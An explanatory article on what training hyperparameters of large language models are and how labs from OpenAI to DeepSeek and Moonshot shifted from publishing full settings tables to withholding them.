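# Publication of training hyperparameters for the largest AI models, and the trend toward secrecy

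## What are training hyperparameters, and what counts as publishing them?

Training hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses for a machine-learning model before and during training, not the numbers the model learns. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, they include the number of layers, the learning rate and the batch size. Until about 2022, the developers of the largest language models published these settings in the papers that announced their models, so that other researchers could check and repeat the work. The leading makers of closed models, whose learned numbers stay on servers run by the company or its partners, now withhold these settings. Several makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, still publish many of them.

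Publication is usually partial. A company can disclose a model's size but not its learning rate, or publish the learning rate without releasing the model, so each setting has to be considered separately.

### How a language model learns

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a passage, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds the model existing text and compares each prediction with the token that actually came next. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was one in four, and close to zero if it was near one. The program averages the loss over many tokens.

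What turns the passage into a prediction is a very large set of numbers, the weights (also called parameters), which start out random. For each weight the program calculates a gradient, meaning the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

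Training repeats this with new text for tens or hundreds of thousands of steps. Nearly all the settings in the next part modify that line.

### Optimisation hyperparameters

The **learning rate** sets the size of the step. If it is too high, the weights overshoot and the loss can diverge, climbing without coming back down. If it is too low, the run uses up its text and computing budget before the model has learned what it could. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Predictable Scale* by training 3,700 models with different settings, using nearly a million GPU-hours. For a model of one billion weights, they tried 120 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The loss formed a bowl with a flat bottom, so it rose very little near the best values but considerably farther away.

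Teams training large models have reported instabilities that did not appear when they trained small models with the same settings. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced these failures in small models by raising the learning rate. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) traces some divergence to corrupted training text, which leaves a different pattern in the weights, so a diverging run does not prove that someone chose the learning rate badly.

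**Batch size** is the amount of text, usually counted in tokens, over which the program averages the gradient before it takes a step. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient and requires many steps one after another, which leaves processors underused. A very large batch gives a precise estimate, but past some point more text adds hardly any precision, and the same supply of text allows fewer steps. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses the term "critical batch size" for the rough compromise between saving time and saving computation. The batch size that gives the best loss may not use the hardware well. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best batch for a model of 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens is only about 1.6 million tokens, which they noted may be too small to use modern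 chips fully. They also found that a larger batch needs a higher learning rate, so either number is much less informative without the other.

Developers change the learning rate during training according to a **schedule**. During **warm-up**, they raise it from near zero, because large updates are risky while the weights are still close to random. Later, during **decay**, they lower it so that the weights can settle. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) trained its DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model on 45 trillion tokens, raising the rate to 0.00026 over the first 2,000 steps. It held the rate there until 28 trillion tokens, lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of that value by 40 trillion, and kept it there to the end.

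The final learning rate matters as well as the peak. Li and colleagues found that the best peak was lower when the rate fell only to a tenth of its peak than when every run finished at the same very small rate. A peak learning rate published without its schedule is therefore ambiguous. The batch size can also have a schedule. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) derives the best batch size schedule for any given learning-rate schedule and reports lower losses than with a fixed batch. DeepSeek nonetheless kept the batch for V4.1-Flash fixed at 100.6 million tokens.

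The **optimiser** is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Adam, for years the usual choice, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so all weights move by broadly similar amounts, whatever the size of their gradients. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how fast older gradients drop out of those averages, and a third, ε, is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A newer optimiser, Muon, works on whole matrices of weights at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on the two models that preceded V4.1-Flash, describes using Muon for most weights and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the rest. DeepSeek's engineers rescaled Muon's steps so that they could reuse learning rates suited to AdamW, and the same learning rate would produce different steps without that rescaling.

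**Weight decay** shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which keeps them from growing without limit. **Gradient clipping** caps the overall size of the gradient, so that one unusual batch cannot change the weights drastically.

### Architecture hyperparameters

Before any of this, the developer has to choose the model's shape. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar **layers**, one after another. Inside the stack, a list of numbers represents each token, and the length of that list is the **width** (papers call it the hidden or model dimension). Each layer contains several **attention heads**, separate units that each draw information from other tokens in the passage.

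In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer also holds many alternative blocks of weights, called **experts**, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Each layer has one expert that is always used and 384 others, from which the router picks six. The model has 1.6 trillion weights in total but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token, so a single figure for its size can be misleading.

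### Settings for reinforcement learning

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training then trains it to answer questions, write code or use tools. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

This stage has its own hyperparameters in addition to a learning rate and a batch size. One is the number of rollouts per prompt, or how many separate attempts the model makes at each task, so that the training program can compare better attempts with worse ones. Another choice is the design of the reward, which can be as simple as whether code passes its tests or as complex as a second model's judgement of style and safety. Clipping here limits how much one update can change the probability of what the model wrote,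 which differs from the gradient clipping used in pretraining.

Developers can be open about one stage and vague about the other. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models released that year. Its account of post-training compares the reinforcement learning to that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and names the broad subjects of the training problems, but gives no figures for rollouts or clipping.

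### A worked example: GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model of 2020, shows what full tables used to look like. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, printed one row of settings for each of eight model sizes and put the remaining settings in an appendix. For the largest model, the row and the appendix together come to this:

| Setting | Value for the largest GPT-3 model |
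|---|---|
| Layers | 96 |
| Width | 12,288 |
| Attention heads | 96, each of dimension 128 |
| Context (longest passage) | 2,048 tokens |
| Batch size | 3.2 million tokens, rising from 32,000 early in training |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00006 |
| Warm-up | linear, over the first 375 million tokens |
| Decay | cosine, to 10% of the peak by 260 billion tokens, then constant |
| Optimiser | Adam, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95, ε = 10⁻⁸ |
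| Weight decay | 0.1 |
| Gradient clipping | 1.0 |
| Training text | 300 billion tokens |

The first two lines nearly determine the model's size. Each layer in a transformer of this type has four square matrices for attention and two matrices four times as large for the rest of the layer, or about 12 × width² weights in total. Ninety-six layers of width 12,288 therefore hold 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion weights. Most of the remaining weights are in the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. The number of heads doesn't affect the total, because the heads divide the width between them (96 × 128 = 12,288). Brown and colleagues chose the exact shape largely to spread the work evenly over their processors, citing earlier evidence that the loss is not very sensitive to the shape.

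Dividing the amount of text by the batch size gives the number of training steps. At 3.2 million tokens a step, 300 billion tokens take 93,750 steps, though the true count was somewhat higher because the batch started small. Under Adam, a learning rate of 0.00006 means that a weight typically changes by at most about 0.00006 per step. The smallest model in the table, with 125 million weights, had a learning rate ten times as high and a batch of half a million tokens. Brown and colleagues were following a known pattern in which larger models can use larger batches but need smaller learning rates. Researchers have since turned such patterns into formulas for adapting settings from small models to large ones.

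Six years after GPT-3, DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with the same β₁, β₂ and weight decay, though with AdamW instead of Adam. The batch was more than thirty times larger. The model's 2,000 warm-up steps used about 200 billion tokens, two-thirds as many as GPT-3's entire training run.

The table also allows anyone to calculate the **training compute**, the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). To make a prediction the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so two operations. Calculating the gradients takes about twice as much again, four more. Hence the usual approximation, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) writes as C = 6ND:

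training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues used the unrounded count of 174.6 billion weights and reported 3.14 × 10²³. The formula leaves out the attention operation, which they put at under a tenth of the total for the models they compared. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* uses the same formula but writes the number of tokens as batch size times number of steps.

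For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the weights active for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about thirty times the figure for GPT-3. The formula doesn't include the learning rate or any other optimisation setting, so a developer can publish a model's compute without revealing those settings. An outsider who knows any two of compute, active weights and tokens can work out the third.

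### What hyperparameters are not

Labs decide separately whether to publish hyperparameters and each of the other things that go into a model or come out of it.

The weights are the product of training. OpenAI published GPT-3's settings but kept its weights, selling access to the model through its own service. With gpt-oss, it released the weights but withheld most of the training settings.

Training data includes both the text and the proportions in which the developer mixes it. Brown and colleagues published the proportions for GPT-3 but did not release the finished dataset. A filtered crawl of the web supplied 60% of the training examples and Wikipedia supplied 3%, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times and less than half of the crawl. The mixture resembles a hyperparameter in that the developer chooses it, but it belongs to the training recipe, a wider term that covers the hyperparameters,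 the data mixture, the stages of training and the engineering methods.

Those methods can matter as much as any listed hyperparameter. While training the V4 models, DeepSeek's engineers saw sudden spikes in the loss. Going back to an earlier saved state helped only temporarily. They traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. One of their two remedies was to have the router temporarily use slightly older weights whenever a spike occurred, which slowed training by about 20% while active. They published this remedy, which a list of learning rates and layer counts would not include, and admitted that they did not fully understand why it worked. The code that carries out all these instructions on thousands of processors is separate from both the hyperparameters and the methods.

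Finally, pretraining loss is a result of training rather than a hyperparameter. It is the model's average error on text held back from training, and is also called log-perplexity. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on one standard collection of text, which is a log-perplexity of about 3.02. Such a figure means little unless the reader knows which text the developer measured it on, and it does not directly show how the model was trained.

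### A ladder of disclosure

These distinctions suggest a scale for comparing developers:

| Rung | What the developer publishes | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about training or results | Test the finished product, if it is on sale |
| 1 | Outcome measures only: benchmark scores, pretraining loss | Compare the model with others |
| 2 | Size and compute: weights, training tokens, FLOP | Judge the scale of the run |
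| 3 | Architecture hyperparameters: layers, width, heads, experts | Build an untrained copy of the network |
| 4 | Optimisation hyperparameters: optimiser, learning rate and schedule, batch size, weight decay | Start a similar run without searching for settings |
| 5 | The full recipe, with data and code | Repeat the run, given the hardware |

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which gives benchmark scores but not the model's size, is on rung 1. GPT-3 is on rung 4, and its published data proportions meet part of rung 5. DeepSeek's V4 models are also on rung 4, and DeepSeek published a good deal of engineering detail about them. Ajroldi and colleagues come close to the top. They trained on a named dataset with named software and released all their runs, with saved models and losses for each combination of settings. But their largest model has 1.7 billion weights, about a thousandth as many as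 DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Developers sometimes disclose details from a higher rung without completing a lower one. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card lists the larger model's 36 layers, width of 2,880, 64 attention heads and 128 experts per layer, which is rung 3 information. But it only partly covers rung 2, giving the amount of training text as "trillions of tokens" and the computation as 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Converting those hours into FLOP requires guessing how efficiently the chips ran. The card's pretraining section does not give the learning rate, batch size or optimiser.

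Releasing weights puts a developer on rung 3 whether or not it writes a paper. A weight file is a set of labelled tables of numbers. The number of repeated blocks is the number of layers, and the dimensions of the tables give the width and the number of experts. A few architectural choices can't be read from the dimensions. For example, a width of 12,288 could be 96 heads of 128 or 192 heads of 64, and the dimensions don't show how many experts the router should pick. But nobody can run the model correctly without those numbers, so the developer has to supply them in a configuration file or the accompanying code.

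Releasing a model's weights reveals its architecture but doesn't require the developer to disclose the optimisation settings. The learning rate, batch size and schedule controlled how the weights changed during training, but the file contains only their final values. Different training runs can produce models of similar quality, and the final weights contain at most indirect traces of the settings used. The optimiser's running averages would reveal more, but they are useful only for resuming training, and developers usually leave them out of a release. A user who downloads gpt-oss can therefore run it, modify it and count its experts without knowing what learning rate OpenAI used.

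## How did labs go from printing full tables to printing none?

Labs held back weights, training data and code years before they held back hyperparameters. For a while OpenAI disclosed more of its hyperparameters while becoming less open about its models.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model of 1.5 billion weights, but released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the full weights, the training code and the dataset of 8 million web pages because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and accepted that some other researchers could reproduce the work. It released a version with 345 million weights in May and the full model's weights and code in November, and described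 the staged release as a test case for developers of later models.

AI researchers normally shared their trained models at the time, and many disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some of them thought OpenAI had withheld it only to attract press coverage.

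Despite OpenAI's caution about GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave the model's 48 layers, width of 1,600, context of 1,024 tokens and batch of 512 passages in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They wrote that they had tuned the learning rate by hand for each of four model sizes, but they didn't print the values. This was probably not secrecy, since GPT-2 largely followed the design of the first GPT, whose paper had included its learning rate.

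With GPT-3, a year later, OpenAI did the reverse: it printed the full table of settings and kept the weights.

### Full tables without the weights

DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, followed the same pattern in December 2021 with Gopher, a model of 280 billion weights. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) printed a row of settings for each of six model sizes. They described the warm-up (1,500 steps), the optimiser (Adam) and the data mixture, of which 48% came from DeepMind's own collection of web pages and 27% from books. They also reported that they had to tighten gradient clipping from 1 to 0.25 for the two largest models to keep training stable. They had stored Gopher's weights in a low-precision number format to save memory, but later found that this made the model perform somewhat worse, and they gave the details in an appendix called "Lessons Learned".

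Three months later DeepMind published a paper that was more useful to its competitors, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It introduced Chinchilla, which used about as much compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the weights and more than four times the training text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. The paper includes a table of Chinchilla's hyperparameters and lists the changes from Gopher, such as the switch from Adam to AdamW.

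*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* also gives a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Earlier research at OpenAI had suggested putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. DeepMind found that the number of weights and the amount of text should grow in roughly equal proportion. By one of its estimates, a model the size of GPT-3 needed 3.7 trillion tokens of text, about twelve times what OpenAI had used. Any lab could apply the rule. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, lists the switch to this rule as one of four main reasons leading models shrank after GPT-4.

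Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, followed in April 2022. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, announced that Google had trained it on 6,144 chips at 57.8% of their theoretical speed. The settings were in the accompanying paper, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces many of them. Google's researchers also reported that the loss spiked about 20 times. They responded by restarting from a saved copy from about 100 steps before the spike and skipping the text that had triggered it. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training, still cites this account when discussing spikes in its own runs.

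Meta disclosed the most. It deliberately modelled OPT-175B, released in May 2022, on GPT-3, with the same width and the same number of layers and attention heads. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) gives a peak learning rate of 0.00012, twice GPT-3's, and a schedule that the team could not keep to. Whenever the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier saved state, so the paper includes a graph of the learning rates they actually used. They also tried replacing AdamW with a simpler optimiser mid-run, but changed back when progress stalled.

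Meta published the code for OPT and the logbook its team kept during training. Hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts over two months. The logbook may well have been more useful than the table of settings to a team attempting its first large run. Meta let anyone download the versions of OPT with up to 66 billion weights, and offered the largest to researchers on request.

| Model | Size (weights) | Layers | Width | Peak learning rate | Batch (tokens) | Outside access to weights |
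|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 80 | 16,384 | 0.00004 | 3 million, later 6 million | None |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 0.0001 | 1.5 million, later 3 million | None |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 118 | 18,432 | 0.01 | 1 million, rising to 4 million | None |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 0.00012 | 2 million | Researchers, on request |

PaLM's learning rate isn't comparable with Gopher's, although the number is 250 times as high. Google trained PaLM with a form of the Adafactor optimiser that multiplies each step by the typical size of the weights it is changing, a number far below one.

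Developers copied settings from these tables. BigScience, an international research collaboration, built BLOOM, a model of 176 billion weights, so that anyone could study a large model. *BLOOM* (2022) gives a peak learning rate of 0.00006 and a warm-up of 375 million tokens, both the same as GPT-3's, and cites the GPT-3 paper as one source for its settings.

In 2022 Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, compared what developers had published about nine models roughly comparable to GPT-3. The developers had almost always disclosed their methods and hyperparameters but were much less open with everything else. Five of the nine models came without training code, and only one, GPT-NeoX-20B from the volunteer group EleutherAI, came with its complete training dataset. As far as Cottier knew, OPT was the first model comparable to GPT-3 whose weights outsiders could obtain.

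Cottier's best guess was that companies published their training settings, while keeping their weights, because it helped them recruit. AI researchers expected one another's work to be reproducible, and they could judge a result better when they could see how someone had achieved it. Credible work brought prestige, so a lab that let its staff publish the details was more attractive to the people it most wanted to hire. Releasing the weights would have meant giving away the product, and some developers also worried about misuse.

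### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI had already departed from this practice once. When it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it published no paper giving the size or training settings of GPT-3.5, the model it ran on. But ChatGPT was a version of an existing product, and OpenAI had announced no change of policy.

It did so on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) runs to 98 pages without a table of training settings. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer, that it had trained the model on public and licensed data to predict the next token, and that it had then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training based on people's ratings of the model's answers. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", it gave no further details about:

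- the architecture, including the number of weights
- the hardware
- the training compute
- the construction of the dataset
- the training method

The list ended with "or similar", which covered the learning rate, the batch size and any other training details. OpenAI promised to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

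The report does have a section on how OpenAI planned the run. Extensive tuning on a model as large as GPT-4 was not feasible, so its engineers had developed methods that behaved predictably from small models to large ones. To test them, they fitted a curve to the final losses of smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute, c is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI added, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. The curve, fitted to runs that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI printed the graph but showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and it left out the fitted numbers and the methods. Readers could see that the forecast had worked but could not make a similar one from what OpenAI published.

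The report gave both competition and safety as reasons for the secrecy. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the reason was mainly competition. He told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that "it is simply a competitive environment". OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate GPT-4 quickly. He said safety would be an important reason in the future, when models could easily do serious harm.

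In an interview with The Verge, quoted by Fortune (2023), Sutskever also renounced OpenAI's earlier openness: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He expected AI to become so powerful that open-sourcing it would make no sense. He was more measured in a talk published that April, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), where he granted that open models keep power from concentrating among those who build the models and that current capabilities were not that high. This case against openness concerned future models, and by his own account OpenAI left out GPT-4's details mainly because of commercial rivalry.

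Some of the reaction was mockery. Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at Nomic AI, objected to OpenAI's silence about its training data, tweeting, "I think we can call it shut on 'Open' AI." Anton Wiehe, co-founder of the German start-up AdaLab, suggested asking OpenAI whether it would consider changing its name.

The GPT-3 paper gave the model's number of weights, but researchers who needed that number for GPT-4 began to guess. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) says the GPT-4 report lacks almost everything necessary to understand the architecture. It uses the report's scaling graph and figures from other models to suggest about 1.1 trillion weights. At the end of 2024, Erdil put the number at 1.8 trillion.

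### Google and Anthropic

Google made the same change in thirteen months. When it announced PaLM 2 in May 2023, it said that the largest version was significantly smaller than PaLM and was trained with more compute and on more text, but it gave no figures for any of the three. CNBC soon learned from internal documents that the training text came to 3.6 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as for PaLM. Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* also reported the figure. Google had published PaLM as research, but it put PaLM 2 straight into its chatbot and other products.

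Google's next models, Gemini, came from Google DeepMind, formed by merging DeepMind with Google's other main AI group. The first Gemini report, in December 2023, named the types of chip and the context length. It gave the number of weights only for the two smallest versions, which were designed to run on phones. Later reports disclosed that Gemini had become a mixture-of-experts model, but didn't give the number or size of its experts. The reports also gave no learning rates for the main models, though DeepMind had published them for all six sizes of Gopher.

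In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had also tightened control over its research papers, with stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Secrecy about hyperparameters was already two years old by then. The new rules affected general findings that a lab could previously publish even while keeping a particular model's settings secret. A result like the Chinchilla rule would presumably now be delayed, if it were published at all.

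Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, never published such a table for a commercial model. Its early research papers described experimental models of up to 52 billion weights. It released the first Claude on the same day as GPT-4 and did not give Claude's size. The documents accompanying later versions became much longer, but the added pages mostly cover testing, safety and the model's behaviour. The Claude 3 document, from March 2024, names the cloud companies and software that Anthropic used for training and gives the cutoff date of the training data. It omits the number of weights and the learning rate. In December of that year, Erdil estimated from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price and speed that it had around 400 billion weights.

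### Meta's slower retreat

Meta kept publishing training hyperparameters for two years after GPT-4, although its rivals had stopped, but it soon became vaguer about its data. Its first Llama paper, in February 2023, named each source of training text and gave its share. The Llama 2 paper, five months later, described only a new mix of publicly available data. Both papers gave learning rates and batch sizes.

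*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published in July 2024, was the most detailed account of a training run at that scale. The largest model had 405 billion weights, in 126 layers with a width of 16,384. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 120 times the compute of GPT-3. The learning rate rose to 0.00008 over 8,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. The batch started at 4 million tokens and grew to 8 million and then 16 million. Like the OPT team, Meta's engineers wrote about failures, counting 466 interruptions in one 54-day period. The paper gave shares for broad categories of data (half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning) but did not name the sources.

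Llama 4, in April 2025, came with a blog post and a short model card instead of a detailed paper. Meta released the weights of two models, which made their architecture public, and gave approximate amounts of training text. It also mentioned MetaP, a new technique for reliably choosing learning rates and other critical settings, but published neither the method nor the learning rates. OpenAI had similarly withheld its methods in the GPT-4 report.

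OpenAI and Google had each gone from publishing a full table to publishing almost nothing with one major release. Meta cut back more gradually. It stopped disclosing its data sources in 2023 and its optimisation settings in 2025. Its Muse models, released in 2026, are closed, so their weights and architecture are not public either.

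## Which developers publish hyperparameters today?

Whether a developer publishes its training settings now depends largely on whether it releases the model's weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta publish test results for their closed flagship models and almost nothing about how they trained them. Makers of open-weight models generally disclose far more. DeepSeek publishes its learning rates, for example, though OpenAI left them out when it released gpt-oss. A few non-commercial projects publish everything, including the data.

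The table below includes some less familiar developers. Moonshot AI is the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, and Zhipu, also in Beijing, makes the GLM series. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit lab in Seattle. Marin is an open research project that began at Stanford University, and Apertus comes from two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre. Each rung is a level on the ladder of disclosure, from 0 (nothing) to 5 (the full recipe, with data and code). Companies disclose more about some of their models than others, so each row covers a single model or family. The year shows how recent the evidence is.

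| Developer | Model | Rung | Published about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (2025) | 1 | Test results; no size or settings |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 3 | Architecture and chip-hours; no learning rate or batch size |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 1 | Test results; no size or settings |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 1 | Test results and type of design; no size |
| xAI | Grok 4 (2025) | 1 | Test results; no settings |
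| Meta | Muse (2026) | 1 | Test results; no architecture |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro (2026) | 4 | Nearly all pretraining settings; data by category only |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (2026) | 3, part of 4 | Architecture, optimiser, form of the schedule |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B (2025) | 3 | Architecture and token count; no learning rate |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.5 (2025) | 4 | Optimiser, learning rate, batch size, token count |
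| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | 4, much of 5 | Settings, code and a large part of the data |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3 (2025) | 5 | Everything |
| Marin | Marin 32B (2025) | 5 | Everything |
| Apertus | Apertus 70B (2025) | 5 | Everything, with scripts to rebuild the data |

Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives slightly more design detail than the documents for the other closed models, describing the model as a mixture of experts trained on Google's own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss curves for some models, but these measure outcomes, so both companies remain on rung 1. xAI has released the weights of two older models, Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025, which made their architecture public. By August 2025 it was already selling Grok 4, which it kept closed.

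OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is the clearest case of a model with open weights but no published training recipe. The larger version has 117 billion weights and uses about 5 billion of them for each token. Moonshot released Kimi K2 a month earlier and published its learning rate and batch size, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss.

### DeepSeek: V3 and V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Pro, described earlier, has 1.6 trillion weights, and V4-Flash has 284 billion weights in 43 layers. *DeepSeek-V4* gives optimisation settings for both. The table compares V4-Pro's settings with those for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024.

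| Setting | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (active) | 671 billion (37 billion) | 1.04 trillion (33 billion) | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) |
| Layers and width | 61 × 7,168 | 61 × 7,168 | 61 × 7,168 |
| Optimiser | AdamW | MuonClip | Muon, with AdamW for some weights |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00022 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Warm-up | 2,000 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
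| Start of decay | 10 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens | "near the end" |
| Largest batch | 63 million tokens | 67 million tokens | 94.4 million tokens |
| Training text | 14.8 trillion tokens | 15.5 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens |

V4-Flash had a higher peak learning rate, 0.00027, and a smaller maximum batch of 75.5 million tokens. The GPT-3 models followed the same pattern, with much wider differences.

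DeepSeek was less exact about the timing of the V4 run than it had been for V3. The V3 report stated that the batch grew from about 12.6 million tokens to 62.9 million over the first 469 billion tokens of training, and it gave the points where the learning rate began to fall and where each later stage ended. For the V4 models, DeepSeek wrote only that the batch started from "a small size" and that the learning rate stayed at its peak for most of the training. Another team could begin a similar run from either report, but with V4 it would have to guess when to start lowering the learning rate. DeepSeek went back to exact token counts for V4.1-Flash, so the vagueness about V4 may have been an accident rather than a new policy.

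In other respects the V4 report lists more settings than older tables did, because the models have more of them. DeepSeek trained the models first on passages of 4,000 tokens and lengthened these in stages to 16,000, 64,000 and 1 million. V4-Flash began with ordinary attention, in which each token can draw on every earlier one. After a trillion tokens, at the 64,000-token stage, DeepSeek introduced a sparse form of attention that needs less computation. V4-Pro used ordinary attention for a longer initial period, but DeepSeek did not say how long.

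Another setting helps keep the experts equally busy. When choosing which experts to use, the router adds a small number to each expert's score. The training program raises that number by a fixed amount when the expert gets too little text and lowers it when the expert gets too much. DeepSeek set the amount to 0.001. It also added a very weak penalty, with a weight of 0.0001, for severe imbalance within a single passage. GPT-3 had no experts, so it had no equivalent settings.

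DeepSeek's account of instability is probably as useful as the numbers. Besides the change to the router, DeepSeek had a second remedy for loss spikes. Each expert in the network multiplies two quantities, and occasionally one of them becomes very large. DeepSeek capped both at 10 throughout the training of V4-Pro and V4-Flash, and found that this removed the extreme values without making the models worse. It credited the technique to a 2025 OpenAI publication, apparently the gpt-oss model card, which mentions this kind of clamping, so even OpenAI's limited disclosure was useful to a competitor.

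### Moonshot: Kimi K2 and K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and called it the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion weights. In the announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the weights by 27 July and to give further details of the architecture and training in a technical report. That report is 47 pages long.

It covers the architecture thoroughly. K3 has 93 layers with a width of 7,168, and nearly every layer has 896 experts, of which the router picks 16 for each token. Tim Rots, an independent developer, tested the description by writing his own implementation from it. His code, *Kimi K3* (2026), produces an untrained network with 2.778 trillion weights, of which 104.1 billion are active. Moonshot's published figures are 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion. Rots still had to choose values for nine items that Moonshot's main table of specifications doesn't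 specify. An outsider can therefore build a very close copy of the untrained network, which is what rung 3 requires.

The optimisation settings are harder to establish. Rots lists a version of Muon that treats each attention head separately, a cosine schedule with warm-up over 1% of training, and passages that grow from 8,000 to 1 million tokens in four stages. His summary omits the peak learning rate, batch size and total amount of text. Without the last two, readers cannot convert the 1% warm-up into a number of steps.

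The amount of text used to train K3 seems to be secret. Nvidia, which offers K3 through its catalogue, lists the size of the training text as "Undisclosed". For DeepSeek-V4-Pro it lists "More than 10 Trillion Tokens" (DeepSeek's own figure is 33 trillion), so Nvidia does fill in that field when it has a figure.

Moonshot appears to have disclosed more about K2's optimisation than about K3's. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Moonshot attributed this to MuonClip, a modified Muon that shrinks certain attention weights whenever the scores they produce pass a set limit. It also published the peak learning rate, the batch size and the points at which the schedule changed. *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026) still gave the amount of additional training, about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images.

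But it released more code. *Kimi K3*, an inventory of the release by Diogenes / Oratis, lists six engineering repositories under permissive licences. They include the software that distributes experts across chips and the system that runs isolated virtual machines for reinforcement learning. The weights have a separate, more restrictive licence.

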